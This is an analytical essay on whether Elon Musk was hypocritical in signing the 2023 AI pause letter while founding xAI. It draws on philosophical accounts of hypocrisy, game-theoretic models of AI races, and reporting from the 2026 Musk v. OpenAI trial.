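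Finally, ChatGPT may have changed Musk's mind over the winter of 2022–23. At the launch discussion he said that "at this point" general AI looked as if it was going to happen, which could mean that he had thought otherwise until recently. The dates would fit, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and Musk was recruiting by February. But that phrase is the only evidence that his belief changed, and he said it five months after the recruiting began. His resentment at missing OpenAI's success would explain the timing equally well. If he did change his mind, he did so before the letter, so he would have signed it after deciding that general AI was coming and that he had better help build it.

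Musk's opposition to one company dominating AI hardly changed. In July 2023 he defended xAI by saying that nobody should want "a unipolar world," the argument he and Altman had accepted over dinner in 2015. On that view a new competitor makes AI safer, whereas the letter's signatories blamed the danger on a race between laboratories. Signing the letter in March 2023 is therefore harder to reconcile with his long-held opinions than incorporating xAI that same month. He could have held both views if he thought a halt for everyone would be best and several competitors would be better than one.

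### Explanations after the event

Musk gave all his explanations for signing after it was obvious that no laboratory would stop. People in that position often rationalise what they did by finding a reason that makes it look sensible, and they frequently believe that reason.

Musk's claim that he never expected a pause is convenient for him. If it is true, he did not misjudge the other laboratories. It also makes the founding of xAI look better, because he would seem to be taking advantage of his rivals if he had quietly hired their staff while expecting them to stop. And it weakens OpenAI's allegation that he backed the pause so that xAI could catch up, since it would make little sense for him to plan around a pause he was sure would not happen.

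There is still good reason to believe Musk's statement at VivaTech that he had not expected OpenAI and Google to stop. Scepticism was common at the time. Mollman quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying in March 2023 that the people behind the letter probably intended it "as a conversation starter". Musk had also seen warnings go unheeded for eight years.

Musk seems to have thought that a voluntary pause was hopeless but that legislation had some chance. In April 2023, when Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began laying the groundwork for AI legislation, Musk posted "Good news!" and wrote that regulation would prove far more important than it seemed. He wrote this within weeks of the letter, before he had xAI's launch to defend.

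His safety case for xAI looks more like a reason he found later. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) summarises it as the idea that a smarter AI is less likely to wipe out humanity. Musk argued that a system built to be as curious as possible would keep people around because they are interesting. Isaacson reports this idea alongside the goals Musk set his team in April, two months after the recruiting and a month after the incorporation. Musk may have had it for longer, but Isaacson places his resentment at being left out of OpenAI's success and his worry about chatbots with the wrong politics earlier in the year.

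Some of what Musk has said since is hard to fit with the reasons he gave in 2023. A company doesn't need to come first to be a participant or a counterweight, and at the trial in spring 2026 he said xAI probably would not be the first to reach general AI. But a few months later, according to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), he was explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others do. If that summary is fair, Musk had expanded his justification for building AI since the launch without changing his decision to build it.

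### Asking for what one expects to be refused

Musk may have signed the letter without hope of a pause. If that alone made him insincere, many other signatories would be insincere too.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 responses. They spoke with 21 of the respondents, who ranged from retired academics to heads of companies, and the others filled in short questionnaires.

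Almost none of the signatories who responded had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he had neither expected nor hoped for one and doubted that any signatory really expected it. Some disliked the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. The respondents signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and thought a public statement would help. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others hoped to alert regulators or the public. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy with those side effects even if the moratorium failed.

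Struckman and Kupiec wrote this study for a university course, and they acknowledge that their sample is tiny and biased. Only about a quarter of the people they contacted responded. They did most of the interviews in late April and early May, so their respondents had as much chance as Musk to lower their expectations in hindsight. Musk isn't among the contributors they thank by name. Even so, the study makes his account of his expectations more believable, because so many people with no rival laboratory to defend said the same thing.

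Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of FLI, likewise told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, since many were afraid of sounding like Luddites.

The difficulty is that the letter asks laboratories to stop, and people normally make a request only if they think it might be granted. Putting a view on record doesn't require that expectation. A judge who writes a dissent knows the court has already decided, but the dissent is sincere because the judge believes it.

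The signatories addressed the letter to the laboratories but published it where legislators, journalists and other researchers would read it. Someone who thought the laboratories would refuse could still hope to influence these other readers, and Tegmark pointed to the Senate hearings that followed as a success of that kind. Signing for that reason was somewhat less than candid, because readers who saw more than a thousand names under a demand for an immediate halt could reasonably have thought that most of those people considered a halt possible.

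Musk's stated aim was more limited than Tegmark's. At VivaTech he said only that he wanted to be on record, not that he wanted to start a debate or push governments to act. Being on record mostly benefits the person who signs, who can later point to the warning. Tegmark shared Musk's low expectations but refused to draw the same conclusion from them. Musk told his launch audience in July that general AI was going to happen and that the only choice was whether to watch. In the September interview, Tegmark complained of a "disturbing defeatism" among people who call superintelligence inevitable, and said that it was not.

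Expecting a refusal therefore doesn't make Musk's call insincere. It would be insincere if he hadn't wanted a pause, or if he would have resisted one that the others had agreed to. The evidence that he wanted one is his own consistent testimony and that of Altman, who had reason to be harsh. In an interview that Isaacson quotes, Altman called Musk "a jerk" but added, "I think he does really care." Whether Musk would have resisted a pause was never tested, because the others didn't agree to one.

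Musk has been less keen on having his signature on record since other people began to cite it. OpenAI's lawyers asked him about the letter in a deposition that Particle.news' *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides* dates to September 2025. PoweredbyAI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'* (2026) reports that during those questions he attacked OpenAI's safety record and claimed that xAI did better. At the trial the following spring, he replied that the letter was non-binding. This fits poorly with his statement at VivaTech that he signed it to be on record, since that implies he wanted people to remember his signature.

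## Whether it was hypocrisy

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman made an early version of the complaint on 12 July 2023, the day Musk announced xAI. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) quotes him as saying he looked "a little bit askance at signing a six month pause" while trying to speed up one's own effort.

Hoffman had a stake in the matter because he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was building its own large models and would compete with xAI for researchers and chips. He had also once sat on OpenAI's board. But he called Musk one of the great entrepreneurs of the time, so he was not entirely hostile. Inflection was closer to GPT-4's level than xAI was, and a halt at that level would probably have helped it more, so he was not defending his company against the pause. He had the facts right, though his rivalry with Musk is a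 reason to discount his tone.

Hoffman didn't use the word hypocrisy. Whether the facts justify it depends on what hypocrisy is, and philosophers have given several answers.

### Four accounts of hypocrisy

On the simplest account, a hypocrite says that people ought to do something and then doesn't do it, like a man who lectures his neighbours about recycling but throws his own bottles in the rubbish. Roger Crisp and Christopher Cowton, in *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness* (1994), treat such inconsistency as one form of hypocrisy alongside pretence, blame and complacency. A complacent person takes pride in meeting small moral demands and ignores the large ones. Crisp and Cowton argue that all four forms involve a failure to take morality seriously.

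Pretence means leading others to think that one's motives or commitments are better than they are. Suppose a man volunteers at a food bank only because a possible employer sits on its board, and lets the other volunteers think he came to help. He says that hungry people should get food and he hands it out, so his actions match his words, but he is still a hypocrite. Béla Szabados and Eldon Soifer work through many such examples in *Hypocrisy: Ethical Investigations* (2004), and distinguish hypocrites from people who have changed their minds or lack willpower.

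Other philosophers concentrate on blame. R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), argues that anyone who blames another person takes on a commitment to examine their own conduct by the same standard. A manager who reprimands her staff for lateness but thinks nothing of coming in late herself shirks that commitment, and so protects herself from criticism while denying her staff the same protection. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), state the condition more exactly. The hypocrite has a "differential blaming disposition", meaning that she is disposed to blame others, but not herself, for violating a norm, and has no good reason for the difference. In their view she thereby loses the right to blame anyone for violating that norm. Losing that right does not make the manager's criticism false, since her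 staff were still late.

Benjamin Rossi, in *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* (2018), looks instead at the gap between the commitment to a norm that people express and the commitment they actually have. A head chef might discipline cooks for shouting, shout at them himself, feel guilty each time and never try to stop. He blames himself as readily as he blames them, so he seems not to meet Fritz and Miller's condition for hypocrisy. On Rossi's account he is a hypocrite, because someone who cared about the norm as much as he implies would try to change. Rossi made this argument in a reply to them, *Feeling Badly Is Not Good Enough* (2020).

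Weakness of will can look like hypocrisy, but it doesn't describe what Musk did. A doctor who tells patients to stop smoking but sneaks cigarettes after work may believe the advice and regret each lapse. Musk spent months recruiting researchers and setting up a company, and he has never called any of it a lapse. Hypocrisy also doesn't require lying, which means asserting something one believes to be false, because a hypocrite can mislead people with true statements or by keeping quiet. If Musk did want a pause, he wasn't lying when he signed the letter, though he could still have been a hypocrite.

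### Word and deed

Musk was hypocritical if he publicly endorsed a standard and then broke it. He did endorse the letter, but he did not break its literal demand, because xAI trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months it covered. A critic needs a broader standard, such as "nobody should add to the race". That standard fits the letter's purpose, although the signatories never stated it as a rule.

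Even then, the argument is missing a step. Imagine a bay where the fish are running out. A fisherman signs a petition for a catch limit on every boat and keeps fishing while he waits for an answer. He thinks it would be best if the whole fleet stopped, but that if the others carry on, he would lose his living by staying in harbour and save very few fish. These beliefs are consistent, because the first compares outcomes for the whole fleet and the second is about one boat's choice if the others keep fishing.

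Signing a call for every laboratory to pause could commit Musk to holding back alone if one laboratory's restraint would persuade the others, or if building powerful AI is wrong whatever anyone else does. Most people think of robbery in the second way, and wouldn't excuse a robber because the gang would have gone ahead without him. But the signatories didn't object to powerful AI in itself. They wanted laboratories to wait until there were good grounds for confidence that the risks were manageable.

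Musk's position was harder to defend than the fisherman's, because he was more like a man who buys his first boat in the same month that he signs the petition. This man doesn't contradict himself either, but he adds to the damage and becomes one more owner who has to agree to any limit. His purchase is also a reason to doubt how much he wants a limit.

Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, used a similar inference in her closing argument in May 2026. According to KTVU, she suggested to the jurors that if Musk really believed general AI had to come from a non-profit, open-source company, he would have set up his own company that way, and she pointed out that he launched it for profit. Eddy treated the mismatch as a sign of what Musk believed, which is sounder than treating the inconsistency itself as the offence. Musk's reply was that he objected only to converting a charity.

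### Blaming others for racing

Anyone who accuses Musk of hypocrisy has to name the norm he holds his rivals to but not himself. He has blamed OpenAI for several things, and not all of them apply to xAI.

The pause letter contains less blame than people remember. Its signatories objected to a race between laboratories, but FLI attributed the race to competitive pressure, which is closer to an excuse than an accusation. By signing, Musk said that the laboratories should stop, not that Altman was a worse person for having continued.

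It is also doubtful that Musk ever accepted a norm against racing. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified at the 2026 trial about a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk discussed his departure. According to KTVU, Achiam understood that Musk wanted to build general AI very fast because he feared that someone else who got it "would do the wrong thing with it". Achiam told Musk in front of the staff that this sounded unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass.

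Achiam was recalling an argument from eight years earlier, and he has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. If he remembers correctly, Musk thought the danger lay in who won the race and considered himself a suitable competitor. Had Musk also condemned others for racing, he would have been exempting himself in the way Fritz and Miller describe. Their condition allows for exemptions made for a good reason, and Musk would say that he takes more care than his rivals. Whether he does depends on xAI's safety practice, which developed later.

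Musk's attacks on OpenAI have been much more pointed than anything in the letter. Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that he told Altman in 2020 that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" after its deal with Microsoft, and suggested that it should at least change its name. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026) quotes his main complaint in court, that "you just can't steal a charity". This complaint doesn't apply to xAI, which was never a charity.

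OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt tried to show that Musk would have done the same thing given the chance. Piedmont Exedra reports that Savitt brought up the offer Musk and several for-profit investors made for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, implying that Musk would have run them as a business. This comes closer to a double standard. However, the bidders were offering to pay the non-profit about $97 billion, and buying a charity's assets is different from taking them. The figure comes from OpenAI's counterclaims, which call the bid a sham.

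The charge of selective blame is strongest over openness. According to OpenAI, Musk claimed in his first lawsuit that the company had promised to make its latest technology open source. Robertson reports that when Savitt asked Musk in 2026 whether xAI had made its own most advanced models open source, he replied, "No, but it will." Musk could argue that only OpenAI had made such a promise, but he had answered "yup" to an early email saying that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. He may well be hypocritical in blaming OpenAI, but that is unrelated to the pause.

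Musk has not exempted his own company from his concerns about safety, at least in words. He conceded at the trial that xAI shares the risk that comes with pursuing profit, which someone with a differential blaming disposition would probably deny. Wallace would ask for more, since a person can admit a fault under cross-examination without examining it seriously. Musk also had little freedom to elaborate. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that SpaceX had recently acquired xAI and was in the quiet period before a share offering, when securities rules limit what a company may say.

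### The judge's remark

The best-known comment on Musk's position came from the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. On 30 April 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo urged her to admit expert testimony that AI could wipe out humanity, telling her, "We all could die." According to Reuters, she replied that it was "ironic that your client, despite these risks, is creating a company" in the same field. Newsday (2026) also quotes her as saying that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

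The judge made the remark about irony while ruling on evidence, though news reports often quote it as if it were a judgement on Musk. She kept the testimony out and told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, because the trial was not about those dangers. She added that she might see such a trial in a federal court one day. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* places the exchange before the jury came into the room, so the jurors did not hear it in the courtroom.

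She pointed out that Musk's lawyer was relying on a danger that Musk himself was contributing to, if it was real. The fisherman's defence is as good a reply to this as to any other observation that his actions didn't match his words. She did not say that Musk's fear was a pretence, and she did not need to decide whether it was.

### What Musk left unsaid

The argument from pretence is harder for Musk to answer. It requires that he had an interest readers of the letter would have thought relevant, and that he knowingly led them to believe he had none or let them go on believing it.

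Musk's interest was plainly relevant, because he was asking the leading laboratories to stop while he prepared to compete with them. A reader who knew this might still have agreed with the letter, but would have wondered whether Musk had signed as a worried observer or as a competitor. Likewise, readers are entitled to know if a scientist who calls for a drug's withdrawal owns shares in the maker of a rival drug, even if the scientist is right about the drug.

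It is harder to say whether Musk misled anyone, since he never falsely said that he was staying out of AI. Silence misleads people only when they have reason to expect to be told. Readers of the letter had some reason, because the list of signatories gave affiliations and Musk's entry left out the one company of his that competed with the letter's targets. Listing no affiliation at all would have been less misleading.

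In Musk's defence, the company was not much of a secret after the February report and the public filing in Nevada, so OpenAI exaggerates when it calls the incorporation "clandestine". But few readers of an open letter check company registers, and the filing did not come to light until 17 days after FLI posted the letter. During those 17 days, journalists wrote most of the first wave of stories about the letter, and a typical reader would not have known about the company.

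The omission doesn't show what Musk intended, since FLI may have written his entry. New companies also tend to keep quiet while they hire, which is a reasonable explanation for not announcing xAI in March but a poor one for signing the letter without mentioning it. If the company had to stay secret, Musk could have chosen not to sign, since the letter had plenty of other signatories.

He may also have kept quiet so that the letter would be taken seriously. If the list of signatories had shown that the most famous of them was starting an AI laboratory, much of the coverage would have been about him. In that case, his silence would still have misled readers about how much weight his signature deserved, but not about his wish for a pause, which is what the pretence account mainly concerns. So the omission alone doesn't show whether he was hiding a selfish motive or protecting a sincere one.

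It also matters whom Musk told about the company. A business doesn't owe its competitors notice of its plans, so OpenAI has little reason to complain as a rival. FLI had more, because it lent the letter its name and would suffer if a prominent signatory had a hidden interest. If Musk told FLI about the company, FLI bears much of the responsibility for the entry. If he didn't, he misled the organisation he was supposedly helping. Neither Musk nor FLI has said whether he told it.

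### The request for documents

OpenAI alleges a second non-disclosure from the same spring, which, if true, would be worse than the first. According to its counterclaims, Musk's personal lawyer contacted the company a few weeks after the letter and demanded confidential internal documents. He presented the request as the concern of a former donor and director who wanted to be sure that Microsoft was not exploiting or corrupting OpenAI. When OpenAI asked for the usual restrictions on how Musk could use the material, the lawyer allegedly answered that OpenAI would "regret this conversation". OpenAI says Musk never disclosed during this time that he was building a competitor.

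If this is accurate, it fits the pretence account much better than the signature does. An open letter is addressed to everyone, and one name among a thousand makes little difference to it. Here, Musk's lawyer privately asked a particular company for information that a competitor could use, and gave a public-spirited reason for the request.

The allegation comes from an opponent, and it has other weaknesses. OpenAI says Musk criticised it on national television two weeks after he got the documents, and cites a mid-May CNBC interview, so he would have received them around the start of May. By then the Nevada filing had been public for more than two weeks, and Musk had talked on Fox News about founding an AI organisation. The Financial Times had also reported in April that he was discussing the venture with investors, as Metz and McBride note. OpenAI's executives may not have heard about the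 venture from Musk, but they could easily have learned of it from public sources.

### The question in court

Savitt raised the non-disclosure with Musk on 30 April 2026, the day of the judge's remark. Musk answered that he and hundreds of others had signed "just an open, non-binding letter". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, The Verge's running coverage, reports the exchange in two sentences and records no follow-up question. It doesn't make clear whether Savitt meant disclosure to the public, to FLI or to OpenAI.

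OpenAI stated in its counterclaims that xAI was incorporated before Musk signed the letter, so the reversed order in The Verge is more likely to be the reporter's mistake than Savitt's.

The fact that the letter was non-binding has no bearing on whether Musk should have disclosed his interests. Letters to a newspaper aren't binding either, and readers still want to know if a writer who opposes a new supermarket owns the shop next door. The number of other signatories is slightly more relevant, because it reduces the weight of any one name. But Musk's name was fourth on the list, and reporters gave it far more attention than most of the others.

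Musk could have given a better answer, such as that newspapers had already reported his plans or that FLI compiled the list. He may have said neither because they were untrue or because he hadn't thought of them. Another exchange in the same cross-examination suggests he hadn't thought of them. Savitt asked whether Musk had ever posted on Twitter about regulating AI, and Robertson writes that Musk didn't know off the top of his head. Musk had welcomed the Senate's first steps towards AI legislation in an April 2023 post, and mentioning it would have helped him. Since he was a poor witness even when the facts were on his side, his poor answer about xAI is only weak evidence of a guilty conscience.

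The trial ended on 18 May without settling any of this, because the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes their verdict as "essentially" a technicality. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own, KTVU reports, and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

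A statute of limitations limits how long a person has to bring a claim, here two to three years. A court that finds a claim late doesn't need to decide whether it had merit. The jurors therefore neither cleared OpenAI of betraying its mission nor found that Musk had acted in bad faith. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he sued only once the company had become a serious competitor to xAI, but the jurors could reject that theory and still conclude that he was late. No one asked them whether he should have disclosed xAI when he signed the letter.

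Many people nevertheless took the trial as a verdict on character. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) argues that the trial exposed an industry full of the power struggles and profit motives its leaders had once warned against. That may be a fair impression of three weeks of testimony, but it comes from the evidence rather than the finding, and it applies to both sides.

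### If the list had named xAI

One way to see how much depends on Musk's silence about X.AI is to suppose that his entry had read "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla, Twitter & X.AI" and that everything else had happened as it did.

If Musk had disclosed his commercial interest in AI when he signed, the charge of pretence would be much weaker. Readers could have judged that interest for themselves, as they could with Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who signed as the heads of AI companies. The argument from inconsistency would be unchanged, because it does not depend on secrecy. Hoffman's complaint would also still apply, because he objected to signing while speeding up AI work, and Musk would have been doing that openly.

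Disclosure might even have made the signature more persuasive. A founder who asks for a rule that would bind his own company takes a risk that an outsider does not, provided the company is likely to reach the limit. xAI was not about to reach it in 2023, so the risk was small, but it would have grown if the pause had been extended. Musk could have turned the most awkward fact about his signature into a point in its favour by adding a line saying that xAI would stop whenever the others did.

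This would have brought Musk bad publicity and let his competitors start responding to him earlier. Those are ordinary business problems, and a person can avoid them without being a fraud. They are also fairly small next to the dangers he said he was worried about.

### How much commitment the signature implied

Even full disclosure when he signed would not have settled Rossi's question of whether Musk was as committed to a pause as he implied. The question is hard to answer partly because signing an open letter implies little. Several signatories disliked the text, and most of those Struckman and Kupiec surveyed did not expect a pause. If signing meant only that a person would prefer everybody to stop, Musk easily meets that standard, since he has said the same thing in public many times since.

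Readers who knew that Musk was founding an AI company when he signed the letter would also assume that he was willing to have it stop along with the rest. Musk has never denied this, but he did not offer to stop either. xAI's launch announcement contained no promise to join a pause if its competitors agreed to one. Such a promise would have carried almost no risk, because he didn't expect them to agree, and it is the obvious thing for a committed supporter of a joint pause to say. He may have thought the promise pointless for the same reason, but he had also thought the letter pointless and signed it anyway.

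Musk's former colleagues had doubted his stated motives long before the letter. In 2017, during the argument over who would control OpenAI's planned company, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk. He wrote that Musk claimed not to want to control the final AI, but that in the negotiation "you've shown to us that absolute control is extremely important to you". OpenAI quotes the email with cuts in its counterclaims, and Musk had described the control he wanted as initial. Still, the email is better evidence than anything OpenAI's lawyers have written since, because Sutskever wrote it before xAI existed, when nobody was preparing for a trial and he still hoped to work with Musk.

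The email concerns control, though, and a person can badly want control of AI and also want everyone to slow down. Such a person would build a laboratory whether or not a pause came, and would accept a pause that also bound all his rivals. A person who used the letter only to trouble OpenAI would have behaved the same way in 2023, because there was no joint pause to test his motives. The difference would show later, in how he responded when governments or competitors proposed rules that would also limit xAI.

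## The bet that rules would not come

Someone who sincerely wants every AI laboratory to stop may still decide to open a new one. The no-rules bet is the argument for doing so:

1. A joint pause, binding every key developer, would be the best outcome.
2. It will not happen.
3. One developer's decision to stay out would not bring it about.
4. One more developer of the right kind would make AI less dangerous.
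5. So the best course left is to build, and to keep asking for rules.

Musk has never laid out the bet like this, but his remarks around xAI's launch in July 2023 cover most of it. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), quotes him saying then that he had been "somewhat reluctant to do anything in this space" because the power of a digital superintelligence worried him. That reluctance matters because the bet only makes sense for someone who would prefer not to be in the race, and a person eager to build AI could use it only as an excuse.

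### Wanting a halt but not halting alone

Suppose two developers can each pause or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two games, and the other developer's payoffs mirror them. Higher numbers are better. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters.

| Developer's choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival pauses | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Assurance game: rival pauses | Assurance game: rival races |
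|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In both games a developer does better if both pause than if both race. But if the rival races, the developer gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A developer with either set of preferences can therefore campaign for a joint pause and refuse to stop alone without contradicting himself.

The two games differ in what a developer gets by racing when its rival has paused. In the prisoner's dilemma it does better by racing (4 instead of 3), so each developer will race whatever the other does, and only an enforced rule can keep both paused. In the assurance game it does worse by racing (3 instead of 4), perhaps because the technology is so dangerous that winning is hardly worth it. Each developer will then pause as long as it expects the other to. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player could do better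 by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both race, while the assurance game has a second, in which both pause.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would be an assurance game, which it calls a "trust dilemma", because the dangers are so great. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms competition between states as both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Companies probably face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma than states do, because a company can win a market while most of the harm from an accident falls on other people.

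How much Musk's pessimism matters depends on whether he was in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would race even if his rivals had stopped, so his forecast hardly affects his choice, and he should want a law that restrains him too. In an assurance game, he races only because he expects his rivals to. If he came to expect them to stop, he should stop as well, and a public, verifiable commitment of the kind the letter asked for might be enough.

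### Whether a pause would be best

Most signatories would accept that a joint pause would be best, but that depends on how people would use the time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that divide their computing power between improving their models, making them safe and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them, while a laboratory that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that sets the best pace for the three jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

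Gan borrowed the 75 per cent from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and presents the numbers as illustrative. The period it models also starts with AI far beyond GPT-4, so the model can't be used to estimate the benefit of a six-month pause in 2023. It better explains why delay helps at all. In the model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower laboratory has learned more by the time its models become dangerous. Without that learning, delay only means living longer with risky systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. A pause would therefore do little good if researchers simply waited. The signatories wanted researchers to use it for safety work, so their proposal met this condition, at least on paper.

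### Whether rules were out of reach

It was easy to predict in March 2023 that the laboratories would not pause for six months. Musk's bet depended on binding rules not arriving for much longer than that, because a laboratory takes years to build and xAI would go on affecting the field long after September 2023. The failure of one letter is weak evidence for a prediction covering that whole period.

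Tegmark disputed the forecast in his interview with Albergotti. He cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and pointed to biotechnology, where companies must convince a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it. He thought lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China, since the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a Chinese company building something the party can't control. Tegmark was campaigning for a pause, and many popular ideas never become law, but these are still reasons to put the chance of rules well above zero.

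The evidence since then is mixed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on "pacing the frontier" from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, so slowing down now has support inside the businesses the letter addressed. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. So far there has been no joint pause, as Musk predicted.

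Musk had less reason to be confident in 2023 than he sounded. According to Farrow, he once told colleagues at OpenAI that it had a "0%" chance of "being relevant", but it was leading the field a few years later.

### Whether entry makes the prediction come true

Predicting that people will not cooperate can make cooperation less likely, particularly when the forecaster is one of the people who would have to cooperate. Musk's founding of xAI could have made rules less likely in a few ways.

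If a joint pause needs the consent of five developers, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Adding a sixth such developer lowers it to 26 per cent. Real developers watch one another, so the effect of adding one could be smaller or larger, but a newcomer seldom makes unanimous agreement easier.

Entering the race also changes what the other laboratories expect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed experiments on social dilemmas and concluded that people cooperate more when they have reason to believe that others will not defect. The laboratories could see that one of the best-known people calling for a halt was hiring their staff, which in an assurance game is a reason to keep racing.

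Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) give some direct evidence of how racers respond to each other in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired up volunteers and had each choose in every round between safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

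The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's last choice did. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was less consistent.

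The researchers had not planned these last analyses in advance. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everybody, and no one joined a race halfway through. With those reservations, the findings suggest two problems with the bet. A newcomer who cuts corners may lead others to do the same, and a newcomer starts behind, where people seem most tempted to cut corners.

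In Musk's defence, xAI was too small in 2023 to have changed much. OpenAI and Google were already racing each other before it had a product. But a laboratory too weak to affect the race or the politics of regulation is also too weak to make AI much safer. If xAI grew large enough to do the good Musk had in mind, it could also do the harm his critics feared. The bet therefore succeeds only if xAI greatly influences safety but has little effect on everyone's willingness to stop.

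The claim that one developer's abstention would not bring about a pause is also true, but abstaining can still be worth something. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two partly slow down as well, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The result applies to an established laboratory, which xAI was not, and in some versions of the model rivals respond to small acts of restraint by speeding up.

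Musk also had choices besides being a spectator or a participant. He was very rich and owned a social network, so he could have spent his money and attention on getting rules passed, on safety research, or on independent audits. None of these would have added a competitor. The bet compares building only with doing nothing, so it does little to show whether building was better than these alternatives.

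### Could and would

Whether a new developer is "of the right kind" depends on how its founder behaves once he has rivals, investors and thousands of chips. So the bet requires predicting Musk's own behavior as well as everyone else's. Philosophers have long disputed how people should treat facts about their own future conduct when deciding what to do.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. The philosopher Holly Smith devised the original in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986. An editor invites Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, the second best would be for him to decline, and the worst would be for him to accept and never write it. He is able to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Should he accept?

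The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main answers. Actualists hold that Procrastinate should decline because he would not write the review if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he should accept because he could write it, and accepting is part of the best course open to him. On their view, his bad habits don't excuse him.

Both answers have embarrassing implications. Under possibilism, people can be obligated to take a step that leads to the worst result, and a friend who knew Procrastinate well would surely advise him to say no. Actualism lets people escape obligations by being unreliable. In the entry's extreme example, a man will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill the one, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

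For someone in Musk's position, the best course might be to found a laboratory, run it more carefully than his rivals run theirs, and stop when they stop. Staying out would be second best, and founding a laboratory that races as hard as the others would be worst. If he would race once he had a laboratory, an actualist tells him to stay out. A possibilist tells him to found the laboratory and run it carefully, and so condemns the racing that follows. Neither would advise him to found the laboratory and race.

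Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they agree with possibilists more than one might expect. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they accept that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write the review. He can't do both, but he can still do everything he ought to, because if he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, and the reason for saying no would disappear. His expected failure is a reason to turn the job down, but not a reason to leave the review unwritten once he has accepted.

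In the same way, a founder can't justify racing by treating his own racing as a fixed fact. In December 2025 Musk said that he would slow AI down if he could, but that he couldn't. He could not slow down the industry, and it was reasonable for him to take other people's choices as given, but he controlled the pace of his own company. The pressures he cited in predicting that his rivals would race also acted on xAI, so he had to account for them when he predicted what kind of developer it would be.

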